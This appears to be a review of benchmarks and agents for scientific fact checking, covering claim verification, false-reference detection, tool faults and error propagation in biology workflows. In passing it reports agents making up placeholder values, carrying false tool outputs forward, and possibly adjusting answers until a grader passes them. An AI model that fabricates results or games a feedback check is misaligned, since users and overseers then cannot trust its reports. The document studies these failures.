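Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested whether agents can work out what the literature as a whole shows, rather than what particular abstracts show, as SciFact does. They took 718 claims from five expert-curated databases. Of the claims, 531 concern biology, mainly protein interactions and gene regulation, and the rest concern planets and atomic nuclei. The correct verdict for each claim, "support" or "refute", came from the curators' decisions. A system could answer "uncertain", but this never counted as correct.

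Even with a relevant abstract chosen by an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right verdict on only 60.3% of 406 claims about molecular interactions. With five abstracts from a single search, it was right on 52.2%. On the largest set of claims, which covers signalling molecules and their receptors, its accuracy fell from 53% without any search to 48% with the five abstracts. The model too often answered "refute" when the abstracts merely failed to support the claim.

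The researchers built an agent called ProClaim that searches in rounds:

1. It searches PubMed and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar.
2. A smaller model extracts facts from the papers and labels each one as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. The agent saves the facts and their sources in a file outside the main model's context.
3. A separate classifier scores whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is below 0.8, the agent searches for what is missing, for up to four rounds.
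4. The agent gives its verdict based on the saved evidence.

The evidence saved in one round guides the next search, which is the "recursive knowledge construction" in the paper's title. ProClaim was right on 73% of all claims, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents that had the same search tools. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from the claims about planets and nuclei. On the biology claims, all three were right about 77% of the time according to the published figures, while ProClaim's main model processed roughly two to seven times as much text as the other agents.

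Tests on a sample of 200 claims give better evidence for parts of the design. Given the same papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 77% of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full texts where available and 65% when it read only the abstracts. ProClaim was right 77% of the time when its classifier decided when to stop searching, but 65% when it was instructed to use all four rounds. Forcing Saqlain's agents to use their whole search budget might therefore achieve little, and an agent probably does better if it stops once it has enough evidence.

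### EMBL AI Librarian and the limits of papers

The service described in *EMBL AI Librarian* searches the literature for another agent. A language model turns each plain-language question into as many as seven queries, using different names for the same gene, protein or disease. Europe PMC returns up to 50 papers for each query. The software ranks the paragraphs of the papers it can read in full, and the model then picks the most relevant sentences. The service sends these sentences to the other agent with their sources.

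The developers tested claim checking on claims from two of the databases that Ai and colleagues used. A simple agent that read the evidence once and gave a verdict was right 66% of the time with Librarian and 51% of the time with PubMed and Semantic Scholar. With Librarian, ProClaim's accuracy rose from 75% to 80%. ProClaim's gain is less certain, because Ai and colleagues later reported about 79% for it with its original search tools on nearly the same claims.

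Librarian also helped with questions whose answers appear only in the body of a paper. On 91 such questions, GPT-5.4 was right 17.6% of the time from memory, 70.3% with a web search and 78.9% with Librarian. The developers included only questions whose source paper Librarian could read in full, which favours their system.

Questions about database records (DbQA) were an exception. Librarian, the literature search tool, slightly lowered the accuracy of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on them. With it, GPT-5.4 answered slightly more of the questions, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 50.5% to 47.7%. These differences are too small to show that the papers lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped.

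The test allowed only one request to Librarian per question and 1,500 characters of evidence, so a longer search might have found more. The developers plan to add databases such as UniProt and ChEMBL to the service.

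## What should an agent conclude when a database has no match?

When an agent checks whether a cited paper exists or whether a gene has a certain alias, the database may return nothing. An empty result has four common causes, and only one of them counts against the claim.

| Cause | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The thing doesn't exist | A language model invented the paper | Look for positive evidence of invention, such as a DOI that leads to another paper |
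| The database doesn't cover it | The agent searches PubMed for a paper from a machine-learning conference | Search a database that does cover it |
| The query was wrong | The agent types "LPM10" instead of "LMP10" | Try another spelling, field or identifier |
| The service failed | The server rejects the agent's access key | Retry, or report that the check did not run |

In the last three cases, the correct verdict is "not enough information". Even a true absence refutes only some claims. For example, a complete database of published protein interactions would have no record of an interaction that nobody had tested, but the proteins might still interact.

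The weight of an empty result depends on how reliably the search finds things that do exist. Call that probability s. Gaps in coverage, bad queries and server failures all lower it. If a share p of the items don't exist, and the search never returns a record for one of those, then:

P(doesn't exist, given no match) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose 2% of the items an agent checks don't exist. If the search finds 65% of the real ones, an item with no match has only a 5.5% chance of being nonexistent. The chance rises to 29% if the search finds 95% of real items, and to 95% if it finds 99.9%. An agent can therefore draw a strong conclusion from an empty result only when the database is nearly complete and the query is sound.

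Researchers who audit reference lists don't treat a missing match as proof that a reference is false. The pipeline in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of references to two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A manual check of the rest found that when the pipeline missed a real reference, it was usually because the reference cited a non-academic source or because software had extracted the title badly. Even after searching Google Scholar as well, the researchers didn't call any individual unmatched reference false. They treated the unmatched rate from before late 2022 as their method's error rate and counted only the rise above it. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), 239 of 904 references had no title match in Semantic Scholar. The researchers called a reference false only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it contained verifiably made-up details.

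### A test with known answers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well models and programs detect false references. Reference checking is an unusually clean test of fact checking by lookup. The researchers built most of the false entries themselves, so they know the right answer for nearly every entry, and an entry's few short fields leave much less room for interpretation than a biomedical claim does. Invented papers also have no record to find, so the checker has to interpret an empty result, whereas the BioTool test discarded calls that returned nothing. HALLMARK covers only bibliographic details, so it doesn't test whether a checker would notice that a real PubMed ID points to an irrelevant paper.

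The benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are valid and 1,490 are false. Most of the valid ones come from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references according to fixed rules. They wrote others by hand or with a language model, and collected 108 from published papers. The 14 types of error fall into three levels, according to the effort a person needs to detect them:

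- **Easy** errors need one check at most, such as a DOI that doesn't exist or a year in the future.
- **Medium** errors require a comparison of several fields. A reference might combine a real title with another paper's authors.
- **Hard** errors include a title that is a word or two off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Need", and a realistic paper that is entirely invented.

The two main measures are the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of false references that a checker flags. Neither depends on how common false references are, which matters because 59% of the benchmark's entries are false, far more than in a real reference list. Kim and colleagues also report several summary scores and how well a checker's confidence matches its accuracy. One summary score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely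 the verdicts agree with the truth.

### What lookups did to the error rates

Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference in Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and arXiv (a site for preprints). In a second setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call bibtex-updater, a program that compares a reference with several databases. These are the results on the main set of 606 false and 513 valid references, all from May 2026:

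| System | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 78.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% |

With lookups, GPT-5.1 caught about 79 more false references but also wrongly flagged about 34 more valid ones. False positives increased much more for Claude, whose rate more than tripled.

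Kim and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to the agent's tendency to flag a reference as soon as any one database had no match. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them.

The instructions probably encouraged this. Models without tools could answer "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", but the agents' instructions listed only "valid" and "hallucinated". The instructions for bibtex-updater also listed "not_found" as a sign of a false reference. The comparison between models with and without tools therefore reflects the change in prompt as well as the effect of lookups.

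Prompts alone can have a large effect. In a test on 150 references without tools, a prompt that encouraged GPT-5.1 to answer "uncertain" reduced its false positive rate from 58.0% to 25.0%, but its detection rate also fell from 91.4% to 80.0%. A prompt that was simply shorter reduced the false positive rate to 21.2%, so encouraging "uncertain" answers may not explain the whole improvement.

Database coverage matters at least as much. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater on 341 journal-article references that ChatGPT had written and two other researchers had checked by hand. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid references, compared with 47.0% for the machine-learning papers, and still detected 97.5% of the false ones. The databases index the valid articles well, so the agent rarely had to interpret a missing or partial match.

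A model can make the same mistake with its own memory. When asked about 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 couldn't recall who wrote any of them and flagged 92% as false. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it couldn't recall. Looking up a very new paper may not help, because Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar take weeks to months to add new preprints. When tested on 35 real preprints from February 2026, 15 of 18 checkers flagged every one.

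These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may interpret a missing record more carefully. But no model can tell from an empty result alone whether a paper is fictional or just missing from the index.

### Rules for combining several databases

To separate the decision rule from the model, Kim and colleagues had a program search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of every reference in the main set. A record counted as a match if its title was at least 85% similar. They then applied three rules to the same search results:

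| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three have no match (consensus) | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The consensus rule reduced false alarms by a factor of about 15. Simple probability explains most of this. If each of the three databases independently lacked 35% of real papers, 73% of real papers (1 − 0.65³) would be missing from at least one database, but only 4% (0.35³) would be missing from all three. Real databases don't have equal or independent gaps, but these figures are close to the measured rates.

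The consensus rule also missed three quarters of the false references. Many of them have a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so a title search returns a record instead of an empty result. The checker has to compare the other fields with that record. bibtex-updater combines both kinds of evidence and detected 82.0% of false references, with a false positive rate of 5.1%.

A record that contradicts a claim is usually better evidence against it than a missing record. The human gene's record refuted the claim that LMP10 lies on chromosome 8, which an empty result could not have done.

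The program only approximates what the agents did. Its false positive rate under the first rule was 72.9%, compared with 47.8% for GPT-5.1 with lookups, so GPT-5.1 must have accepted many references that had no match. The comparison between rules is more reliable than the exact rates.

A failed service makes the first rule much worse. If one database is down and the checker treats the error as "no match", it will flag every reference. Kim and colleagues had to leave Semantic Scholar out of this experiment because the server rejected their access key. Their software uses a safer rule for DOIs. It flags a DOI only when doi.org reports that it doesn't exist, and treats a timeout, a block or any other server error as inconclusive.

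Unfinished lookups can be common. In one run of bibtex-updater, 53.7% of references had at least one. With proper access keys and a slower rate of requests, this fell to 10.0%. Each reference also took less than half as long to check, because the program spent less time on retries.

False alarms are more common for papers from some conferences than others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false positive rate was 44% for ICML papers and 9% for CVPR papers. None of the valid ICML references had a DOI, while all the CVPR ones did. An agent that treats a missing identifier as suspicious therefore penalises authors for how a conference publishes its papers.

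### When only 2% of references are false

A false positive rate of a few per cent can still mean that most flags are wrong. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of references that are false, then:

share of flags that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic value for p, so 20 of 1,000 references would be false and 980 valid. The last row of the table shows a cascade, in which bibtex-updater checks every reference first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigates only those that bibtex-updater leaves unresolved.

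| System | False references caught (of 20) | Valid references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| Cascade | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Lookups didn't make GPT-5.1's flags more trustworthy, because its detection rate and false positive rate both rose by about 16% in relative terms. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 11% without tools and 4% with bibtex-updater as an optional tool.

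Even with the cascade, two out of three flags would be false alarms. Its false positive rate is 3.7%, so if errors were independent, a paper with 50 valid references would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.963⁵⁰).

The true share of false references may be well below 2%. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by GPTZero, a maker of AI-text detection software, that found false references in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference, or 1.1%. Most of the references in those 53 papers were presumably real. The audit may have missed cases, but if only 0.1% of references were false, just 3% of the cascade's flags would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that checks a mostly correct table of genes or identifiers.

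A conference therefore needs people to check the flags. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, searched several databases and the web for the references in its submissions. The organisers say the system had a significant false positive rate. For example, it flagged references whose titles authors had translated into English. The conference rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

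A high false positive rate is more acceptable when someone checks their own draft, because they can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. It is also more acceptable in a batch that is already suspect, because a larger share of the flags will be right. If 30% of the references were false, 47% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right despite its high false positive rate.

### A cascade of fixed rules and a model

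The first stage of the cascade works as follows:

1. bibtex-updater looks for obvious faults, such as a future year or a DOI that doesn't exist.
2. It searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and the computer science bibliography DBLP. It scores each candidate record, with 70% of the weight on the title and 30% on the authors.
3. It compares the best candidate's DOI, title, authors, year and venue with the reference.
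4. It labels the reference valid, false with a specific fault, or uncertain.

Only the uncertain references go to the second stage, where a language model can use up to five tool calls on each. In the main set of 1,119 references, the first stage decided 882 and sent 237 to the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 151 of those, accepted 2 and left 84 undecided. With the undecided references counted as flagged, the cascade has a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%.

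Judging by these numbers, the model added almost nothing to the verdicts on this set. A rule that flagged all 237 uncertain references would have changed only two verdicts. The rule would have worked because at least nine in ten of those references were false. The researchers had counted a scraped reference as valid only after confirming it in databases, so the first stage could confirm nearly all the valid ones.

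The model was much more useful where database coverage was poor. In a test with 152 valid biomedical references, the first stage couldn't decide 71% of them, so treating every undecided reference as false would have wrongly flagged all of those. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade reached a verdict on every valid reference, with a false positive rate of 18.9% and a detection rate of 97.5%. If 2% of references were false, about 10% of its flags would be right, which is a more realistic expectation for biology than 35%.

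The high scores on machine-learning papers may be inflated because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's error types partly follow the program's own checks. They treat the results of the program and the cascade as an upper bound and leave them out of the ranking. On a second set of 831 references, the cascade had a false positive rate of 5.8%. At that rate, about 26% of its flags would be correct.

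When the researchers audited the benchmark's labels, they found 52 real papers that they had wrongly marked as false. The program bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them, which is some evidence that it doesn't merely reproduce the labels.

The order of the two stages also matters. In another setup, GPT-5.1 received bibtex-updater's findings for every reference and made the final decision itself. Its false positive rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4%, still nearly three times the program's own. It also overruled many correct findings. The program alone caught 98.5% of references that listed another paper's authors, but GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% of them, even with the program's findings. In the cascade, the model can't overrule a clear finding because it never receives those references.

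### What counts as a false reference?

A reference can describe a real paper inaccurately, and conferences don't necessarily treat this as fabrication. ICML gave the people overseeing its 2026 reviews a set of rules that differ from HALLMARK's labels:

| Fault | HALLMARK label | ICML rule |
|---|---|---|
| No paper has a similar title | False | False |
| The venue doesn't exist | False | False |
| The title differs slightly from the real one | False | Not grounds for calling it false |
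| The paper is real but the venue is another real one | False | Correct it |
| The authors are those of another paper | False | Correct it, since this is a common software error |

Some of HALLMARK's altered titles differ from the real ones only by a hyphen or a British spelling, which few editors would call fabrication.

Kim and colleagues rescored 20 systems and variants on the second set to measure how much the definition matters. They singled out four error types in which the cited paper exists: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These make up 139 of the set's 519 false references.

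| Treatment of the four types | MCC of the cascade | MCC of bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false references | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count any flag on them as a false alarm | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade is clearly better under the first two definitions, but bibtex-updater ranks first under the third. The cascade flagged 99.3% of these inaccurate references to real papers, and bibtex-updater flagged 59.7%. The extra flags would be useful to someone who wants to correct every detail, but a conference looking for invented papers would have to dismiss them. Switching from the first definition to the third changed the rank of 16 of the 20 systems.

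All three treatments still count a swapped author list and a slightly altered title as false, so none matches ICML's rules exactly. Kim and colleagues present ICML's and ICLR's definitions as different, but ICML describes its rules as ICLR's guidance, so the two may differ little in practice.

An agent can avoid much of this problem by reporting which field is wrong. "The paper exists, but the venue is wrong" is more useful to an editor than "false". *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores checkers using separate labels for errors in the title, authors, venue, year and identifier. The benchmark also puts blog posts, code repositories and other non-academic sources in their own category, so that a checker doesn't treat their absence from a bibliographic database as evidence that they were made up.

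## What happens when a tool fails or an error is carried forward?

In a task with several steps, an agent uses the reply from one lookup as the input for the next, so one bad reply can make every later step wrong. The agent's chance of preventing this depends on whether it can tell the reply is bad.

| Fault | Example | Clue for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | The server answers "service unavailable" | The error message |
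| Changed tool | The description promises a field called "chromosome", but the reply now calls it "region" | The mismatch between description and reply |
| Plausible but false value | The tool returns chromosome 8 for a human gene on chromosome 16 | None in the reply |

False values are the hardest to notice because they arrive in the right form. The agent made the lookup because it lacked the answer, so it usually has nothing to compare them with. A tool can also start returning false values when a change alters the meaning of its output but not the form. For example, if a tool starts counting DNA positions from 0 instead of 1, every position will be off by one and still look normal.

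### Errors and false values in PlanBench-XL

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) directly compared visible errors to false values. Their benchmark has 327 invented retail tasks, such as finding the payment account behind a delivery. Each task takes at least five tool calls that build on one another. The agent has to search for tools by describing the information it has or wants. Of the 1,665 tools, only 185 work properly. Another 925 are described as outdated or unreliable, and the other 555 exist to create faults.

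To inject a fault, the software removes a useful tool from the search results and puts one or more of these in its place:

- a tool that looks the same but returns an error message
- a tool that looks the same but returns a false value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund
- a tool with a similar name but a different function, which its description states correctly

At least one other route to the answer always remains.

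Liu and colleagues tested ten models. Without injected faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2%, GPT-5.4 51.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 19.0%. GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models each solved at most 3.1%. When faults left only one route to the answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30%, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

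The researchers then disabled the same tools each time and changed only the kind of replacement. False values lowered accuracy the most for all four models in this comparison. In a test with all three kinds of replacement, agents that received a false value used it in a later call 42.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 55.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 75.5% of the time. No agent used an error message in a later call. Replacement tools with a different function caused little trouble because they made up at most 3% of the replacements that any model called.

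Many of the false values were absurd, so a believable one would probably be even harder to catch. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed an account number but received an error message. It then switched to a similar tool, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that string as its final answer.

The benchmark also limits how far the error can spread by rejecting any call that reuses a value from an unreliable tool, a check that real databases do not have.

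### Changed tools in ToolBench-X

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested models on five types of tool fault, including tools that no longer match their descriptions. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks on everyday subjects such as shopping and public services. A language model wrote the tasks and working tools, then altered the tools to add one type of fault to each task. Reviewers checked that every task still had a solution. The twelve models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

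| Fault | Example | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives with an added unit or inside another field | 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Specification drift | A field has a new name, type or unit | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools give inconsistent evidence | 31.9% | 46.0% |
| Invocation error | An argument disappears on its way to the tool | 26.0% | 35.3% |

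The models handled changed tools (specification drift) better than timeouts, even though a timeout is easier to notice. This may be partly because the test's instructions let agents retry a failed tool only once unless they had received a hint. The tasks also differed between faults. Invocation errors were the hardest, perhaps because a tool that drops an argument can return results for a different query from the one the agent sent. The same thing happens when biological APIs silently ignore a misnamed filter.

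Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks, with and without the faults. The faults lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. This figure combines all five types of fault, so it doesn't show the effect of each one. Newer models would probably score higher on both benchmarks.

### Corrupted files and decoys

The stress tests in *BioAgent Bench* are closer to biology, but they use files instead of live tools. The benchmark has ten tasks, such as finding genetic variants in sequencing data. In one set of runs, the researchers corrupted some input files. In another, they added decoy files that the agent should have ignored. They found from the logs that the agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks and wrongly used a decoy in two.

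Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since detecting seven of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The results are still a useful warning, because leading models scored very high on the same benchmark for completing the steps of an analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of them. The model judge that awarded these scores gave more weight to finishing the steps than to getting the right numbers.

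Results also varied when nothing was wrong with the files. GPT-5.2 ran each task four times, and the researchers compared the lists of genes, pathways and similar items it produced. The average overlap between two lists was 0.43, measured as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of 100 genes with 60 in common would have about this overlap.

An agent that analyses a file has all the data in front of it. It can count the rows, look for impossible values and reread the file, which won't change. An agent that queries a database sees only the reply, so it can't inspect records the server left out, but it can send a different query or consult a second database. The detection rate for corrupted files is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would notice a bad reply from an API. Decoy files are a closer match, since the agent has to reject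 them for the same reason it has to reject a mouse gene when searching for a human one.

### How one wrong lookup spreads

Suppose a user wants to know which drugs might bind the protein made by the human gene LMP10. The agent finds the gene's identifier, uses it to find the protein in UniProt, fetches the protein's sequence, searches for similar proteins and looks up the drugs that bind them. If it picks the mouse gene at the start, the other four calls can still succeed. The log will then show five successful calls, even though the last four were based on the wrong gene.

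The chances of success multiply, as they do for the steps within a single lookup, so five independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are not independent, though. A wrong identifier makes later results wrong even if the agent performs every later step perfectly. Errors in several steps can also share a cause, such as an outage at NCBI or a mistaken belief in the model. But a later step can also reveal an earlier mistake, such as when the agent notices that a UniProt entry is for the wrong species.

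Suppose each step in a five-step chain is right 95% of the time when its input is right and always wrong when its input is wrong. The chain succeeds 77% of the time, the same as if errors were independent, but a failed chain has an average of 3.1 wrong results instead of 1.1. Someone reading the log would find several errors with a single cause. If the agent caught and repaired half of its mistakes before moving on, the chain would succeed about 88% of the time (0.975⁵).

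In ToolBench-X, average accuracy across the 12 models was lower on tasks with more tools, falling from 42% with up to three tools to 39% with four and 34% with five or more. If each tool added the same independent risk of failure, 42% accuracy with three tools would imply about 24% with five. The actual decline was smaller, although the longer tasks may have differed in other ways.

An error can continue to cause problems after the last lookup. In one case, incomplete Ebola records led to a believable but wrong start date for the outbreak.

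### Tracing a failure to its source

When a log contains several errors, a tester can look for the cause by correcting one and running the rest of the task again. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, automated this method:

1. An agent answers a question, and the software saves every step.
2. A checking agent compares the factual claims in each step with the literature and the web. It lists the claims that several independent sources refute.
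3. An editing agent replaces one or more of these claims with a correction and leaves the others unchanged.
4. The original agent continues from the corrected step, with everything before it frozen. If its final answer is now right, the method treats the corrected claims as the cause. If not, the editing agent tries other claims until it runs out of attempts.

They applied this to 346 questions about proteins, which the model Intern-S1-Pro answered with tools. It failed on 141.

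| Type of failure | Failures | Fixed by a correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the right evidence but linked it to the wrong answer | 68 | 33 (48.5%) |
| The agent relied on a false fact | 36 | 13 (36.1%) |
| The agent got stuck in a loop of tool calls | 29 | 12 (41.4%) |
| Other | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| All | 141 | 65 (46.1%) |

Feng and colleagues conclude that false facts are especially hard to repair because later steps inherit them and make them worse. This is plausible, but the gap between the repair rates, 36.1% and 48.5%, is small enough to be chance. Both rates may also be too high, since the agent generates the later steps again after a correction and could reach the right answer by luck. Rerunning those steps without a correction would show how often this happens.

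The researchers also propose a severity score, which gives more weight to errors about concepts with many connections to others. A refuted claim has a penalty of 1, an unverifiable claim 0.5 and a supported claim 0. The score multiplies the penalty by a weight:

w = 1 + log(1 + d)

Here d is the number of links the concept has in a graph of scientific knowledge. With natural logarithms, a concept with 20 links has a weight of about 4.0, and one with a single link has a weight of about 1.7. Claims about concepts outside the graph have a weight of 1.

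Central concepts get more weight because more of an agent's later conclusions depend on them. In the repair results, however, corrections worked fairly well for the concepts that caused errors most often, but almost never for rare ones. The weight measures how far an error could spread, and an error with a low weight may still be the hardest to undo.

### Thirteen ways to fail in OmicsBench

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents on longer analyses in which they have to build on their own results. It divides 97 biological analyses into 662 subtasks, which agents receive one at a time in a continuous session. The agents work on supplied files without network access. The 12 models, run in three harnesses, averaged between 0.43 and 0.57 out of 1.

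Every system scored lower on subtasks that depended on its earlier answers than on those that didn't. Scores also fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first and second subtasks. Some of this could be because later subtasks are harder in themselves. A better way to isolate the effect of earlier errors would be to give the agent correct answers to the earlier subtasks and measure how much its score improved.

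To find out what went wrong, Shaked and Nagisetty had Claude Opus 5 read the failed attempts at 150 of the subtasks. It could assign up to five of 13 failure modes to each attempt:

| Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|
| Environment setup failure | The agent couldn't get the necessary software or files to work |
| Input misinterpretation | It misread the data or confused the samples |
| Wrong method substitution | It used a substantially different method |
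| Method misconfigured | It used a suitable method with the wrong settings |
| Incomplete data | It analysed only part of the data |
| Output format violation | It gave the answer in the wrong form |
| Synthetic or placeholder output | It made up values or wrote them from memory |
| Premature termination | It stopped before giving an answer that could be scored |
| Inefficient analysis | It spent its time on unnecessary work |
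| Repetitive retry loop | It kept repeating a failed approach |
| Answer set too broad | It returned too many results |
| Answer set too strict | It filtered out correct results |
| Selection criterion mismatch | It chose results by the wrong measure |

The most common problem for every system was returning far too many or far too few results, which made up 25% to 71% of its assigned failure modes. Synthetic or placeholder output made up 20% of Grok 4.3's failure modes and stopping too early made up 13%, compared with at most 7% and 5% for any other system. A gene list with the wrong members is particularly easy to carry forward because it has the right format for the next step.

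Shaked and Nagisetty checked the judge's consistency by having it label 100 failed attempts twice. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The correction matters because most failure modes don't apply to most attempts, so two sets of labels would often agree on "no" by chance. If the judge assigned each mode to 15% of attempts, for example, chance agreement would be 74.5%, and a kappa of 0.76 would mean the labels matched about 94% of the time.

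This is good consistency, but a judge can make the same mistake twice, and the researchers did not compare its labels with those of human experts. Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, although the researchers removed the models' names from the logs. The frequencies are therefore more useful as a guide to the main problems than as exact measurements.

### Retrying, switching and stopping

Retrying a tool may be enough after a timeout, but it is useless if the tool always returns the same false value. In ToolBench-X, agents retried the same tool after their first failed call in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Models that retried often were not consistently better or worse than those that switched tools. In 48.6% of all failed runs, the agent kept making calls after an error without recovering.

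Telling agents what had gone wrong helped much more than giving them extra rounds. Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance at the tasks they had failed. A short description of the fault raised overall accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the descriptions and 52.0% with the extra rounds. Only the agents without a description had a limit on retries, which may explain some of the difference.

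Extra exploration also helped little in PlanBench-XL. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the software told it to continue exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points. Agents had often already found a tool that could advance the task but chose another one. In failed runs with injected faults, this was true of 71.1% of unproductive calls.

OmicsBench tested a different kind of feedback: if an answer scored below 0.7, the agent was told it had failed and could try again, up to three attempts in total. This raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13. Excluding multiple-choice subtasks, the share of answers that reached 0.7 rose from 15–24% on the first attempt to 22–34% within three. These gains are an upper limit, because an agent can adjust its answer until it passes without correcting the analysis. A user checking an unknown fact couldn't give this feedback,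 because it requires knowing the right answer.

If an agent can't recover from a fault during a fact check, the safest response is to say that it couldn't determine the answer. In PlanBench-XL runs with injected faults, GPT-5.4 did this in 80.6% of its failures. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 71.7% of its failures, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 65.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1% of its failures. Liu and colleagues count all of these outcomes as failures because every task had a solution.

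A harness could diagnose some of these failures itself. It can recognise a timeout and retry after a pause, and it can compare each reply with the tool's description to detect a renamed field or an invalid value, such as a refund status of "tuna". A chromosome number that is valid but wrong would pass both checks, so the harness would need to compare it with an independent source.

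## Can an agent correct its own answer by checking a database?

An agent can check each statement in its draft answer against a database and rewrite whatever fails the check. Researchers call this self-verification. The best-documented example in biology is GeneAgent, which NCBI researchers built on GPT-4 (Wang, Jin and colleagues, *GeneAgent*, 2025).

### How GeneAgent checks a draft

Experiments often give biologists a list of genes that seem to act together. GeneAgent's task is to name the biological process the genes share and explain what each gene contributes. It works in four steps:

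1. GPT-4 proposes a name for the process and writes a few paragraphs about the genes.
2. The agent turns the name into claims, for example that six listed genes are involved in a certain signalling pathway. It uses the gene names to query databases, then labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. It keeps or changes the name in light of these verdicts and adjusts the paragraphs to match. It then splits the paragraphs into claims and checks those, along with the new name.
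4. It writes the final name and paragraphs, using the second set of verdicts.

The agent reaches 18 databases through four APIs:

| API | Databases | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| g:Profiler | Eight, including the Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome | The top five terms for the whole gene set |
| Enrichr | Four pathway collections | The top five pathway names |
| E-utilities | NCBI Gene and PubMed | Information on single genes |
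| AgentAPI, which the researchers built | Four, linking genes to diseases, protein domains, protein complexes and interacting proteins | The top ten entries |

g:Profiler and Enrichr perform enrichment analysis, which finds terms that apply to more genes in a list than chance would predict. The agent mostly used these two to check names, and the other two to check the paragraphs.

### One gene set, from draft to final name

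The preprint of *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six genes: AKT1, CTNNB1, EGF, EGFR, NF2 and PTEN. The set's reference name is negative regulation of EGFR, a receptor that prompts cells to grow. GPT-4's draft name, "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation", was nearly right.

The agent turned this name into a claim about the six genes and queried the databases. The top terms included endometrial cancer, prostate cancer, breast cancer and a stem-cell pathway. None mentioned EGFR signalling, so the agent decided the data didn't directly support the claim and rejected the name. Its final answer, "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation", scored 0.470 on the researchers' scale of similarity to the reference name, down from 0.739 for the original.

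Nothing in the reply contradicted the draft. The agent found no match in a list of only five terms and treated that as a refutation. Reference checkers make the same mistake when one index lacks a paper.

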